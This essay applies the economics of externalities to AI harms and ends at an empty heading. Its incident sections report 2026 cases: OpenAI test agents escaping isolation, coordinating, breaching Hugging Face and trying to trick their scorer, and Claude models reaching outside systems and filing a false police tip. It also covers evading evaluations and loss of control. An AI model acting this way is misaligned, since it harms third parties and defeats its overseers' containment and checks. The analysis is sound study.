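# Where the externality framing fails for misaligned and uncontrollable AI

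## What an externality is and what the usual remedies assume

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it, and that its price does not reflect. Pollution is the standard case. A polluter weighs its own costs against its revenue and leaves out the cost to people downwind. *Externalities*, Helbling's primer for the International Monetary Fund, explains that firms therefore make too much of the polluting good. Economists' general answer is to internalise the cost, which means making the decision-maker bear it and so take it into account.

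The idea has spread to AI policy. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that AI companies will spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers. They compare unsafe AI to a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who bought it.

Many AI harms resemble the faulty brakes, but it is less clear that an AI system beyond anyone's control does. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. In misuse, by contrast, the system does what its user wants, and the user wants something harmful. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control. It is survivable if people can regain control, for instance if an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and engineers find and delete the copies a week later.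 It is permanent if they cannot, either because nobody is left alive or because the systems can defeat every attempt to correct them. Whether the economics of pollution also describes a permanent loss of control depends on what that economics assumes.

### A factory and a laundry

A factory spends 10 on labour and materials for each unit it makes. Its smoke also dirties the washing at the laundry next door, which costs the laundry 4 for each unit the factory makes. The private cost of a unit is therefore 10 and the social cost is 14. Two customers each order one unit. One offers 16 and the other offers 12, and each offers exactly what the unit is worth to them.

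The factory accepts both orders because both pay more than its cost of 10. It earns 6 on the first and 2 on the second, while the laundry loses 8, so together they are no better off than if the factory had stayed shut. If the factory had counted the laundry's loss as its own, it would have filled the order at 16 and turned away the order at 12, for a net gain of 2. This better outcome still includes some smoke, because only the second unit is wasteful, costing 14 in total when it is worth 12.

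In textbook versions, costs rise with output, but the logic is the same. In CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, banana plantations use a pesticide that ruins nearby fishing grounds. Bananas sell at $400 a ton, and the plantations grow 80,000 tons, the point where one more ton would cost them $400. At 38,000 tons, one more ton costs the plantations $295 and the fishermen $105, which together equal the price. Each ton beyond that costs the two groups combined more than the $400 it sells for.

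### Tax, bargaining and liability

The oldest of the three classic remedies is a tax. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou observed that a better contract between the factory and its customers cannot solve the problem, because the harm falls on someone outside the contract. The state can solve it by taxing the activity. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit does to others, here 4. The tax raises the factory's cost per unit to 14, so the factory turns away the order at 12 and fills the order at 16. The government doesn't have to judge individual orders, but it does have to tax the right thing. CORE Econ points out that a tax on bananas gives plantations no reason to switch to a safer pesticide, whereas a tax on the pesticide does. Pigou did not think taxes would always be enough. Where many people's choices interact in complicated ways, as in the layout of a town, he wanted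 an authority with direct control.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that this approach treats the factory as the only party whose behaviour matters. He argued that the harm is reciprocal, because stopping the smoke that hurts the laundry would hurt the factory. If the two can bargain freely, they will reach the efficient result whoever holds the legal right.

Suppose the law lets the factory emit smoke. The factory gains 2 from the order at 12 and the laundry loses 4, so both are better off if the laundry pays the factory between 2 and 4 to refuse it. The factory gains 6 from the order at 16, which is more than the laundry would pay to stop it. If the laundry instead has a right to clean air, the factory will pay up to 6 for permission to fill the order at 16, and the laundry will accept anything above 4. The factory can offer at most 2 for permission to fill the order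 at 12, so the laundry refuses. The factory fills the same orders under either rule, and only the direction of payment changes. In Coase's example, a rancher's third steer tramples $3 worth of a neighbour's crops. Keeping the steer costs the rancher $3 whether he has to compensate the farmer or gives up the $3 the farmer would have paid him not to keep it.

Bargaining can also lead to solutions that a crude tax prevents. Suppose the laundry could dry its washing indoors at a cost of 1 for each unit the factory makes. The best plan is then to fill both orders and dry indoors, for a total gain of 6, but a tax fixed at 4 would still block the second order.

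But bargaining is costly. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. In *Externalities part I*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Autor (2025) gives two conditions for a bargain to resolve the problem: complete property rights and costless negotiation. An airline, for example, cannot negotiate with every homeowner under its flight path. Coase accepted this, and thought that direct regulation could well do better than the market where smoke affects a great many people. The parties also need to know about the harm. According to CORE Econ, the chemical company DuPont polluted local water in West Virginia with PFOA, and for many years only the company knew anything about its effects. The people drinking the water could not bargain because they did not know there was a problem.

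Under liability, the remaining remedy, a court orders the factory to pay the laundry 4 for each unit. The factory makes the same choice as under the tax, but the money goes to the laundry. Liability is most useful for accidents, where harm depends on chance. Suppose the factory creates a risk of fire instead of smoke. Each unit carries a 1 in 10 chance of a fire that does 40 of damage, so the expected harm is still 4. A safety valve costs 1 per unit and halves the chance of fire.

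Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. Without the valve the sum is 0 + 0.1 × 40 = 4, and with it the sum is 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 3, so the valve is worth fitting. What happens next depends on the legal rule:

- Under strict liability, the factory pays for any harm it causes. Its own expected bill is then the same sum that society wants to minimise, so it fits the valve. A unit now costs it 13 in expectation, and it turns away the order at 12.
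- Under a negligence rule, the factory pays only if it took less care than the court requires. It fits the valve and then owes nothing. A unit costs it 11, so it accepts the order at 12 even though the full cost is 13.

Shavell's general result is that when a negligence rule works well, people take the right level of care but still do too much of the activity. Courts nonetheless apply negligence to most accidents and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

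### Who pays and who receives

If we return to the steady smoke and leave out indoor drying, the remedies have the following outcomes. The payment in each of the two bargains is the midpoint of the range both sides would accept.

| Arrangement | Orders filled | Factory | Laundry | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16 and 12 | +8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax of 4 per unit | 16 | +2 | −4 | +4 | +2 |
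| Factory may smoke; laundry pays it 3 to refuse the order at 12 | 16 | +9 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| Laundry has a right to clean air; factory pays it 5 to fill the order at 16 | 16 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Liability of 4 per unit | 16 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

The tax and liability rows show the difference between deterrence and compensation, which people often conflate. The factory behaves identically in both rows because deterrence requires only that the injurer pay. Compensation also requires that the victim receive the money, and the laundry gets nothing from the tax.

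Withholding compensation can even help, because a laundry that recovers every loss in court has no reason to dry indoors, however cheap that is. Shavell notes that if injurers pay the state for the harm and victims bear their own losses, both sides have the right incentives. In *Decoupling Liability*, Polinsky and Che (1991) lower what the plaintiff receives, so that fewer victims sue, and raise what the defendant pays, so that the defendant takes as much care as before. This achieves the same deterrence with lower legal fees. The award cannot fall to zero, because then victims would have no reason to sue and the defendant would pay nothing. Polinsky and Che find the opposite result for very large harms, where the best award is more than the defendant pays and the government makes up the difference.

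So a harm that no payment could repair is not automatically beyond deterrence. Someone does have to collect from the injurer, though.

### Losses that work only through prices

Some losses to outsiders don't call for a remedy. Suppose a rival opens across town and the factory has to cut its price to the first customer from 16 to 13. The factory loses 3 and the customer gains 3. Economists call this a pecuniary externality because it works only through prices. It moves money from one person to another without wasting anything.

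Pigou argued that when a better process lowers prices, owners of old machines lose but buyers gain at least as much, so the owners' loss is not part of the social cost of the new process. He pointed out that anyone who disagreed would have to make railways compensate canals and hold back electric light to protect the gasworks.

The same distinction applies to AI. A translator who loses clients to a cheaper AI service suffers mostly a pecuniary loss, while a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car suffers a real one. The translator's loss may be severe, and fairness may be a good reason to help. But a tax equal to that loss would discourage a change that benefits other people by as much or more.

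### Five assumptions

The remedies work on the factory because five things are true of it.

1. Someone outside the decision bears the cost. If one person owned both the factory and the laundry, she would turn away the order at 12 without any tax or lawsuit. Coase makes this point about a landowner who runs several activities on one estate and simply weighs them against each other.

2. Someone can estimate the harm and put a price on it. CORE Econ warns that costs to outsiders are harder to measure than a firm's own costs. For harm that courts find hard to measure, Shavell suggests that a rough figure may be better than leaving it out. For deaths, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they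 would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, and the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure comes from small risks, and it does not tell us what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

3. The payer and the victim both survive, and money can make the victim whole. The laundry is still there to receive its 4, and 4 really does make up for dirty washing. The factory is still there too, and it can afford to pay.

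4. People can trace the harm to a decision-maker who responds to cost. The tracing need not be perfect. If courts catch the factory only half the time, Shavell's rule is to double the damages, here to 8, which restores the incentive. But there has to be somebody whose choices change when their costs change.

5. The decision-maker knows the risk. Suppose the factory believes that the chance of a fire is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10. It expects to pay 0.4 per unit in damages and sees no point in a valve that costs 1, even though a court would make it pay the full 40 after a fire. Askell and colleagues see the same weakness in AI: companies with inaccurate information about the safety of their own products will invest the wrong amount in it. A tax depends less on this assumption than liability does, because the factory needs to know only the tax rate. The government then has to know the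 risk instead.

A permanent loss of control calls all five assumptions into question. The developer would be among the victims (assumption 1), there are no past cases from which to estimate the harm (2), and there may be no one left to pay, to receive payment or to run a court (3). The system doing the damage may not respond to cost (4). The developer does respond to cost, but may sincerely believe that the danger is small (5).

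## Recorded and forecast AI harms, sorted by who bears the cost

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Because it sorts by cause, an unreliable product and a loss of control both count as malfunctions. A refund can compensate for the harm from an unreliable product, but perhaps nothing could compensate for a permanent loss of control. To show which harms the usual remedies can address, the table instead sorts them by who bears the cost and lists which of the five assumptions hold. Its entries are judgements about the typical case.

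| Harm | Do outsiders bear it? | Can anyone estimate it? | Do both sides survive, and can money repair it? | Is there a traceable decision-maker who responds to cost? | Does the decision-maker know the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher power bills near data centres | Yes, households | Yes, from utility records | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Harm to a product's own user | No, the customer bears it | Usually | Usually | Yes, the developer | The developer often does; the customer often doesn't |
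| An agent breaching a third party's systems | Yes, though the developer suffers too | Roughly | Yes | Yes, once someone finds the source | Often not until later |
| Misuse by attackers | Yes | Partly | Victims usually survive; attackers may be unable to pay | Attackers hide; the developer is easy to find | Attackers do; the developer knows part of it |
| Displaced workers | Yes, but mostly through prices | Yes, as lost wages | Largely | Yes, though there are many employers | Yes |
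| Gradual loss of human influence through many small delegations | Yes, and so does each decision-maker | No | Doubtful | No, millions of people each contribute a little | No |
| Survivable loss of control | Yes, and so does the developer | Very roughly | Yes, unless the damage exceeds what the developer owns | The developer responds; the AI system may not | Poorly |
| Permanent loss of control | Everyone does, including the developer | No, there are no past cases | No | The developer, but only beforehand | Disputed |

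Harm to a product's own user, marked "no" in the table, often needs less intervention than the other harms because it has no outside victim.

### Defects that buyers punish and defects they don't

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two questions that the word "alignment" tends to conflate. Direct alignment concerns whether an AI system pursues its operator's goals. Social alignment concerns its effects on larger groups or society as a whole, including any externalities it imposes.

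Suppose a shop buys an AI purchasing agent that would save it 10 a month if it worked properly. A defect makes the agent order the wrong stock, which costs the shop 6 a month, so the shop will pay at most 4 a month for the agent. If the developer can repair the defect for 1, it will, because it can then charge up to 6 a month more. The agent is misaligned, since nobody intended the wrong orders, but the developer has reason to fix it without a tax or lawsuit.

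Now suppose that the agent orders the right stock but gets its low prices by flooding suppliers with fake enquiries, which costs the suppliers 6 a month. Nobody intended this behaviour either, but the shop still saves 10 and will pay up to 10. A repair costs the developer 1 and reduces the shop's saving to 8, because the agent then sends only honest enquiries. The unrepaired agent yields a total gain of 10 − 6 = 4, and the repaired agent yields 8 − 1 = 7. The shop will still pay more for the unrepaired agent, so a developer that fixes the problem may lose the sale to one that doesn't.

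Misalignment can exist without an externality, and the reverse is also true. An agent that faithfully carries out a fraudster's instructions is directly aligned with the fraudster but harms the victims. Korinek and Balwit conclude that the two problems need different solutions. Direct alignment mostly requires building systems that do what their operators want. Social alignment also needs governance, because the operator's interests conflict with other people's.

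Market discipline has two limits. First, the shop can punish wrong orders only if it notices them and traces them to the agent. If the errors surface two years later, the price will not have reflected them, but that is a problem of poor information between buyer and seller, not an externality. Second, many defects hurt both the buyer and outsiders, like the faulty brakes that Askell and colleagues describe, and the market disciplines the developer only for the buyer's share of the harm. If a defect does 2 of harm to the buyer and 6 to outsiders, and the repair costs 3, the buyer will pay only 2 more for the repaired product, so the developer leaves the defect alone even though the repair would prevent 8 of harm.

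### Power bills, lost work and misuse

Of the harms in the table, higher power bills look most like the factory's smoke. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a bill increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of rising demand from data centres. But a higher bill can include two different losses.

If data centres bid up the price of electricity, households pay more and power generators earn more, which is a pecuniary externality. A data centre can also impose a real cost by asking for more capacity than it uses. Utilities have to build for the demand they expect, and if the data centre then uses less, the regulator may let the utility recover the cost from other customers. Households can therefore end up paying for equipment that nobody needed.

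Ohio's remedy addresses the uncertainty. For up to 12 years, large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, so one that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 pays for 85. Faivre and Cen note that critics see flaws in this protection. Still, the approach is standard economics, and to the extent that it works, it does so because utilities already measure everything it needs and the companies involved are known and solvent.

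Displaced workers are a harder case. Their loss is mostly pecuniary, like the translator's, but Faivre and Cen cite Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that layoffs also hurt other businesses. An employer that replaces workers saves all their wages but bears only a small part of the sales lost when those workers spend less. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that employers automate more than is good for them as a group, and that the right response is a Pigouvian tax. Their argument depends on displaced workers failing to find comparable work and on nobody else's spending making up the difference. Some of the loss is real waste if the argument holds; otherwise, the case for helping the workers rests on fairness.

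Writers and artists also complain that developers trained AI systems on their work without consent or payment. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, one of the cases Faivre and Cen describe, the court held that training on the authors' books was fair use. In Coase's terms, that ruling gives developers the right to train, so authors who object would have to pay developers to leave their books out. That bargain is hard to imagine, because a training set contains millions of works and there is no easy way to tell what any one of them contributed.

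Misuse adds another decision-maker, the attacker, who causes the harm on purpose but hides and may have no money. Attention therefore turns to the developer, which didn't intend the harm but is easy to find and can pay. It is difficult to work out how much of the harm to attribute to the developer. In a threat report covering cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) tried to measure "uplift", or how much more harm an attacker did with AI than without it. Setting a Pigouvian tax would require this figure. If a gang would have stolen 100 without AI and stole 130 with it, the developer's product added 30.

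Nobody can observe how much theft would have happened without AI. Even the total is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues consider harms such as AI-assisted fraud and blackmail well documented, but find little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Better direct alignment doesn't help with these harms, since it also makes the tool more useful to attackers.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The two best-documented cases of AI systems harming outsiders against their developers' wishes happened in the summer of 2026. The more serious involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online.

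According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models ran as agents, operating software themselves to carry out tasks over many steps. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got out, shared their discoveries with one another, and from 11 July ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They took full control of one server and obtained credentials and some private data. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that agents had also entered four accounts on four other services.

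Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' records for 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes their findings. About 1,200 agents had communicated through the unauthorised channel, and 700 of them then took part in the attack. Most had already found a way to produce answers to the test and wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI later found that its scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around, so the effort could not have raised their scores.

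The order in which people found out matters for the economics:

- In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw agents using the unauthorised channel and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what this meant.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught an AI agent in its systems. It did not know whose agent it was. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
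- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began, an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

In the DuPont case, the polluter knew about the harm and the victims didn't. Here the victim knew about the harm but couldn't identify the source, while the source had the evidence in its logs but thought it might be a victim too. Until 20 July, the companies couldn't bargain and the victim couldn't claim damages, because neither company knew it needed to talk to the other.

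The costs fell on both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported that OpenAI had spent 3 million hours of AI chip time on its investigation. Three infrastructure experts valued that at between $4 million and $15 million, though OpenAI may have taken the chips from its existing research budget instead of paying for more. OpenAI also paused some training, and on 26 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, but that figure is a request rather than a measure of the company's losses.

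Most of the five assumptions held reasonably well. Outsiders bore part of the cost. Rebuilding servers and replacing credentials can be given a rough price, though leaked data is harder to value. Both companies survived, and OpenAI could pay whatever a court might plausibly order. Once OpenAI had traced the attack, it changed its behaviour at considerable expense, so a decision-maker did respond to cost. The agents were pursuing a test score and would not have responded to a damages award, but it is enough that the company responsible for them does, just as it is enough that a factory's owner responds to damages for its smoke.

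The assumption that the decision-maker knows the risk fits this incident less well. OpenAI already had a system that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, and was running it on much of its other work but not on this test. OpenAI later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

That makes the ignorance partly a choice. A company that expects to pay for what its agents do has a reason to watch them. If OpenAI skipped the monitoring because most of the potential harm would fall on others, this was an ordinary externality and liability could help. If it sincerely thought the isolation would hold, expecting to pay more would have had less effect. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because OpenAI also stood to lose a lot. The agents caused an outage in its internal systems on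 4 July, later gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and spoiled the test it was running. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this was a failure of direct alignment that spilled over onto outsiders, and its own share of the potential damage was not enough to make OpenAI monitor the agents.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes actions its Claude models took on real websites that no one intended. It covers cases in which a model exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data or evaded the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

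One case became public in more detail. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip about a real case. The police told the Associated Press that the tip went to spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and 81 days to notify the police.

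The tip did almost no financial damage, but only because it went to spam. Had it reached a detective, it could have wasted days of work or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and a payment to the police would have done little for the victim's family. As with the factory's fire risk, the expected harm should guide the developer. A court that awards damages for actual harm would charge Anthropic nothing for this tip but might charge a great deal for an identical one that got through. That approach works on average if courts catch the cases that do harm, but works badly if they miss most of them.

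The police would probably have missed this case. The harm was traceable to Anthropic because Anthropic came forward. Shavell's rule of raising damages to make up for missed cases assumes that the injurer can't control the odds of detection. A developer that holds the only logs has some control over those odds, and higher damages give it more reason to avoid searching the logs or to withhold what it finds.

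Anthropic searched on a very large scale and still found incidents late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 records of test runs. It discovered the fourth, which had happened in January, in August 2026. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found no others as severe.

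The wide search is good evidence that such breaches were rare at Anthropic. But in June, before it looked, Anthropic would presumably have said that its models had never broken into outside systems during tests, and the January case shows that they had done so at least once. A developer that learns about incidents months late will underestimate how often they happen, and it will spend too little on preventing them even if it expects to pay for every one. According to Forlini, the breach at Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's search. One company's disclosure therefore improved another company's knowledge of its own risks, which is a benefit to outsiders that the disclosing company isn't paid for.

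### From survivable to permanent loss of control

OpenAI's agents acted outside anyone's control for some days in July before people regained it. OpenAI deactivated the research model that had driven most of the attack and put it in encrypted storage. The breach was a small, survivable loss of control, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". A permanent loss of control may differ in more than scale, so incidents like this one may be a poor basis for estimating its likelihood.

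People can study an incident only if they are still around and able to investigate it. Suppose the chance of a permanent loss of control is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20 a year. The probability of getting through three years without one is 99.7% in the first case and about 86% in the second. Three safe years are likely either way, so they are weak evidence about which risk we face, even though one is fifty times the other.

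Small accidents can sometimes help people estimate the odds of large ones. An insurer with records of thousands of minor floods can make a fair guess about a major flood because water behaves in much the same way at both scales. Control over AI may instead have a threshold past which people can no longer correct the system. OpenAI could end the July incident because it still held the model and could switch it off. Whether a loss of control is permanent depends on whether AI systems can defeat that kind of correction, and we can't estimate how often they would succeed from cases in which they didn't, or didn't try. The agents in these cases were pursuing a test score or a made-up task. A system deliberately trying to stay beyond human reach might behave quite differently.

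The incidents still show that agents can get out of an environment built to contain them, that hundreds of them can work together without being told to, and that a leading developer can fail to notice for more than a week. A permanent loss of control would probably need something like each of these. The incidents should therefore raise estimates of its likelihood somewhat, relative to a world in which containment had held, though how much is a matter of judgement.

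Developers' tests don't fill the gap either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which risk locking in ineffective measures if they act early and risk serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

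They also describe incentives that economists would class as market failures. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information, and the pace of development pushes them to prioritize speed over managing risk. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such efforts remain voluntary. Information about danger benefits everyone, but whoever produces it bears the cost, so a market will tend to produce too little of it. A regulator can meter electricity use, but it knows less than developers do about the risk of losing control of an AI system, and developers don't know enough about that risk either.

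### Losing influence by small steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through a long series of ordinary decisions to let AI do the work. This could happen without any single system escaping or seizing power, even if each decision is sensible for the person who makes it and each system does what its user asks.

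They argue that these institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because the institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that depends on its citizens' work has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, that dependence weakens, and voting and consumer choice may not be enough on their own to keep institutions serving people. Losses of human influence in one area can then speed up losses in another, for example if companies with few human employees use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

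This resembles an externality. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, and each can hand its important decisions to AI. Doing so saves the company 5 but slightly reduces human influence over the economy, which costs the owners of every company, including its own, 0.01. Each company goes ahead because it gains 5 and its own decision costs it only 0.01. When all 1,000 have done so, each has gained 5 but lost 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so they are all worse off than if none had delegated.

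Nobody knows how large a Pigouvian tax would need to be outside this example, where 9.99 per delegation equals the harm each company does to the other 999. Human influence has no price or unit, and the damage probably isn't spread evenly over the 1,000 decisions. The first several hundred might do no harm, and the loss might become irreversible somewhere after that. There is also no one to sue, because each company's contribution is tiny and none did anything unusual.

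Kulveit and colleagues offer a conceptual argument and don't measure how fast people are losing influence. There are reasonable objections to it. Cheap and capable AI advisers might help citizens notice what was happening and organise against it. People who own shares in highly automated companies would still have legal control over them, and previous waves of automation did not end democracy. The reply is that earlier machines replaced some kinds of work but left people necessary for the rest, and that each company would still have a reason to contribute to a collective problem after people noticed it. Much depends on whether AI eventually replaces nearly all human work or only much of it.

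If the argument is right, the economic remedies have a weakness that doesn't arise with the factory and the laundry. Pigou's tax requires a government that wants to protect the people being harmed. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the government's reasons to protect them weaken as the harm grows. A tax might be feasible early on, but by the time the damage was plain, the government might no longer be willing to impose it.

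## Whether a developer's own exposure to the harm removes the externality

Unlike the factory's owners, the developers of an AI system that permanently escaped control would be among its victims. If that prospect is enough to make them careful, a tax would add little incentive, and something other than an externality must explain why they still take the risk.

### The case that ignorance is the main problem

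A guide for donors from the non-profit Founders Pledge compares AI companies to chemical companies that pollute rivers, because they keep the profits while society bears the costs. Matthew Barnett responded on the Effective Altruism Forum on 24 June 2024, in a comment on Barnes (2024), *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which introduced the guide. He replied that an existential risk (human extinction or a comparably final disaster) falls on developers as well as on everyone else. He thought it unclear whether fully rational and informed developers would have any incentive to race dangerously.

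In his view, the main danger is a knowledge problem, meaning that the decision-maker does not know, or misjudges, how dangerous an action is. Nobody can easily predict how AI will affect the world over several decades, so developers may act unwisely without being irresponsible. A large externality calls for a tax or something like it, whereas ignorance calls for research into what AI is likely to do. The factory that underestimated its fire risk already expected to pay for any fire, so it needed an accurate estimate of that risk.

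A related argument is that people wouldn't fly if the risk of dying in a crash outweighed the value of the trip, so passengers are presumably better off on average, even though a few die. A bridge collapse likewise kills mostly people who chose to cross, but a virus that escapes from a laboratory kills mostly people who had nothing to do with the laboratory, and accidents of that kind can leave the world much worse off. Accidents also tend to limit themselves, because a more dangerous technology attracts fewer users and gives everyone involved more reason to fix it. These pressures don't limit the harm from a technology that hurts outsiders while working perfectly.

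People will still use a technology that is bad for the world if each use brings them a large benefit at little risk to themselves but a large risk to others, and if safety improves so slowly that this stays true. Nuclear weapons fit this description unusually well. A government may accept a high risk to have them because they can deter an invasion, and much of the danger falls on other countries. Engineers can't easily remove the danger, because much of it comes from people wrongly deciding to use weapons that work.

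During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, although it knew some might crash. One crashed in Greenland in 1968 without a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had strong reasons to want safer arrangements, but it couldn't supply a substitute for the bombers, and the United States ignored Denmark's ban on nuclear weapons. The Americans eventually switched to missiles and submarines, and they had time to do so because none of the accidents had destroyed their country.

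AI developers may not get that time. Barnett expects them to have many attempts at aligning general AI systems before any system can overpower humanity, and to learn from each one. That is plausible for ordinary defects, and OpenAI did change its practices after the breach of Hugging Face. But success with weaker systems may be weak evidence about the first system that people cannot correct, and nobody can repair the technology once that system exists. Developers would then have to be deterred in advance by the risk they see to themselves.

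### One part in 8 million

*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, had already argued that a developer's personal risk is too weak a deterrent. Most of the harm from extinction falls on other people, so anyone who risks it for private gain will take more risk than is good for society, even if they care unusually strongly about humanity's future.

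One of her examples is a person deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model yet built. He thinks there is a 1% chance that this is the model that threatens humanity, and calling off the project would badly damage his career. He values humanity's future a great deal, but less than ten times as much as his career, so avoiding a 1% chance of losing that future is worth less than a tenth of his career to him. If stopping would end his career, he would have to value humanity's future at least 100 times as much as his career to stop.

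Suppose a project adds a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and each life is valued at $10 million. The expected loss is 0.01 × 8 billion × $10 million = $800 trillion. A thousand insiders decide on the project and share its profits. Their own part of the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 × $10 million = $100 million, or one part in 8 million. If they expect to gain $10 billion, they go ahead because the gain is a hundred times their own loss, even though almost all of the total loss falls on other people.

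Perhaps the insiders care about their families too. If each values the lives of ten relatives and friends as much as their own, the loss they take into account rises to $1.1 billion, still far below the gain. Or perhaps they are rich and put a much higher price on their own safety. At $1 billion for each insider's life, their expected loss is $10 billion and they break even, but the other 8 billion people still lose $800 trillion in expectation.

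Outsiders may also gain from the project, and Barnett rightly counts those gains against the harm. But even if they gain a hundred times as much as the insiders, the total benefit is about $1 trillion. If each life is valued at $10 million, that benefit justifies a risk of about 1 in 80,000, far below the project's risk of 1 in 100.

### What changes when the risk is high

A fixed dollar value per life gives absurd results when the risk of death is high. Each insider in the example expects to gain $10 million, and her life is valued at the same amount, which implies that she would be just willing to accept certain death for money she could never spend.

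A better comparison is between the developer's present life and the life she would have if the project succeeded. Let her present life be worth 1 to her, death 0, and life after success 1 + g. If the project kills her with probability p, she gains in expectation from going ahead when (1 − p)(1 + g) > 1, or equivalently when p is below g/(1 + g). If success would make her life 10% better, she accepts a risk of death of up to about 9%. If she is already rich and more money would improve her life by only 1%, she accepts a risk of up to about 1%.

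The argument so far supports the view that high risks deter developers, but some developers hope for more than money. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then raises their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%.

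| What success brings the insider | Highest risk of death she would accept |
|---|---|
| A life 1% better | 1% |
| A life 10% better | 9% |
| A life twice as good | 50% |
| 60 years left instead of 40 | 33% |
| 1,400 years left instead of 40 | 97% |

The 97% figure comes from a choice between launching at once and never launching. In Bostrom's fuller models, people can also wait while safety improves, and when the risk starts high, waiting some years is often best. He also counts the interests of everyone now alive, so in his model a typical outsider would want to take the same gamble as the developer. The developer's interests still conflict with those of people who value extra years less than Bostrom assumes, and with those of future generations, whom he deliberately leaves out.

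In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner who weighs everyone's welfare would accept a one-off extinction risk only if it were below 0.28%. An insider who expects the project to make her life 10% better would accept a risk of up to 9%. If the risk is between those two figures, she has a personal reason to go ahead with a project that the planner would stop.

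A developer's own exposure to the harm does not remove the externality at low and moderate risks, because its share of the expected loss is smaller than its expected gain. At high enough risks, its own expected loss exceeds its gain, which deters a developer that understands the danger. A disaster would still harm other people, but the developer no longer has to count their losses to decide correctly. The level of risk needed to deter a developer depends on how much it expects to gain, and someone who expects AI to cure ageing may not be deterred until disaster is almost certain. A developer that goes ahead above that level must be acting out of error, optimism or rivalry.

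### Who would pay to find out

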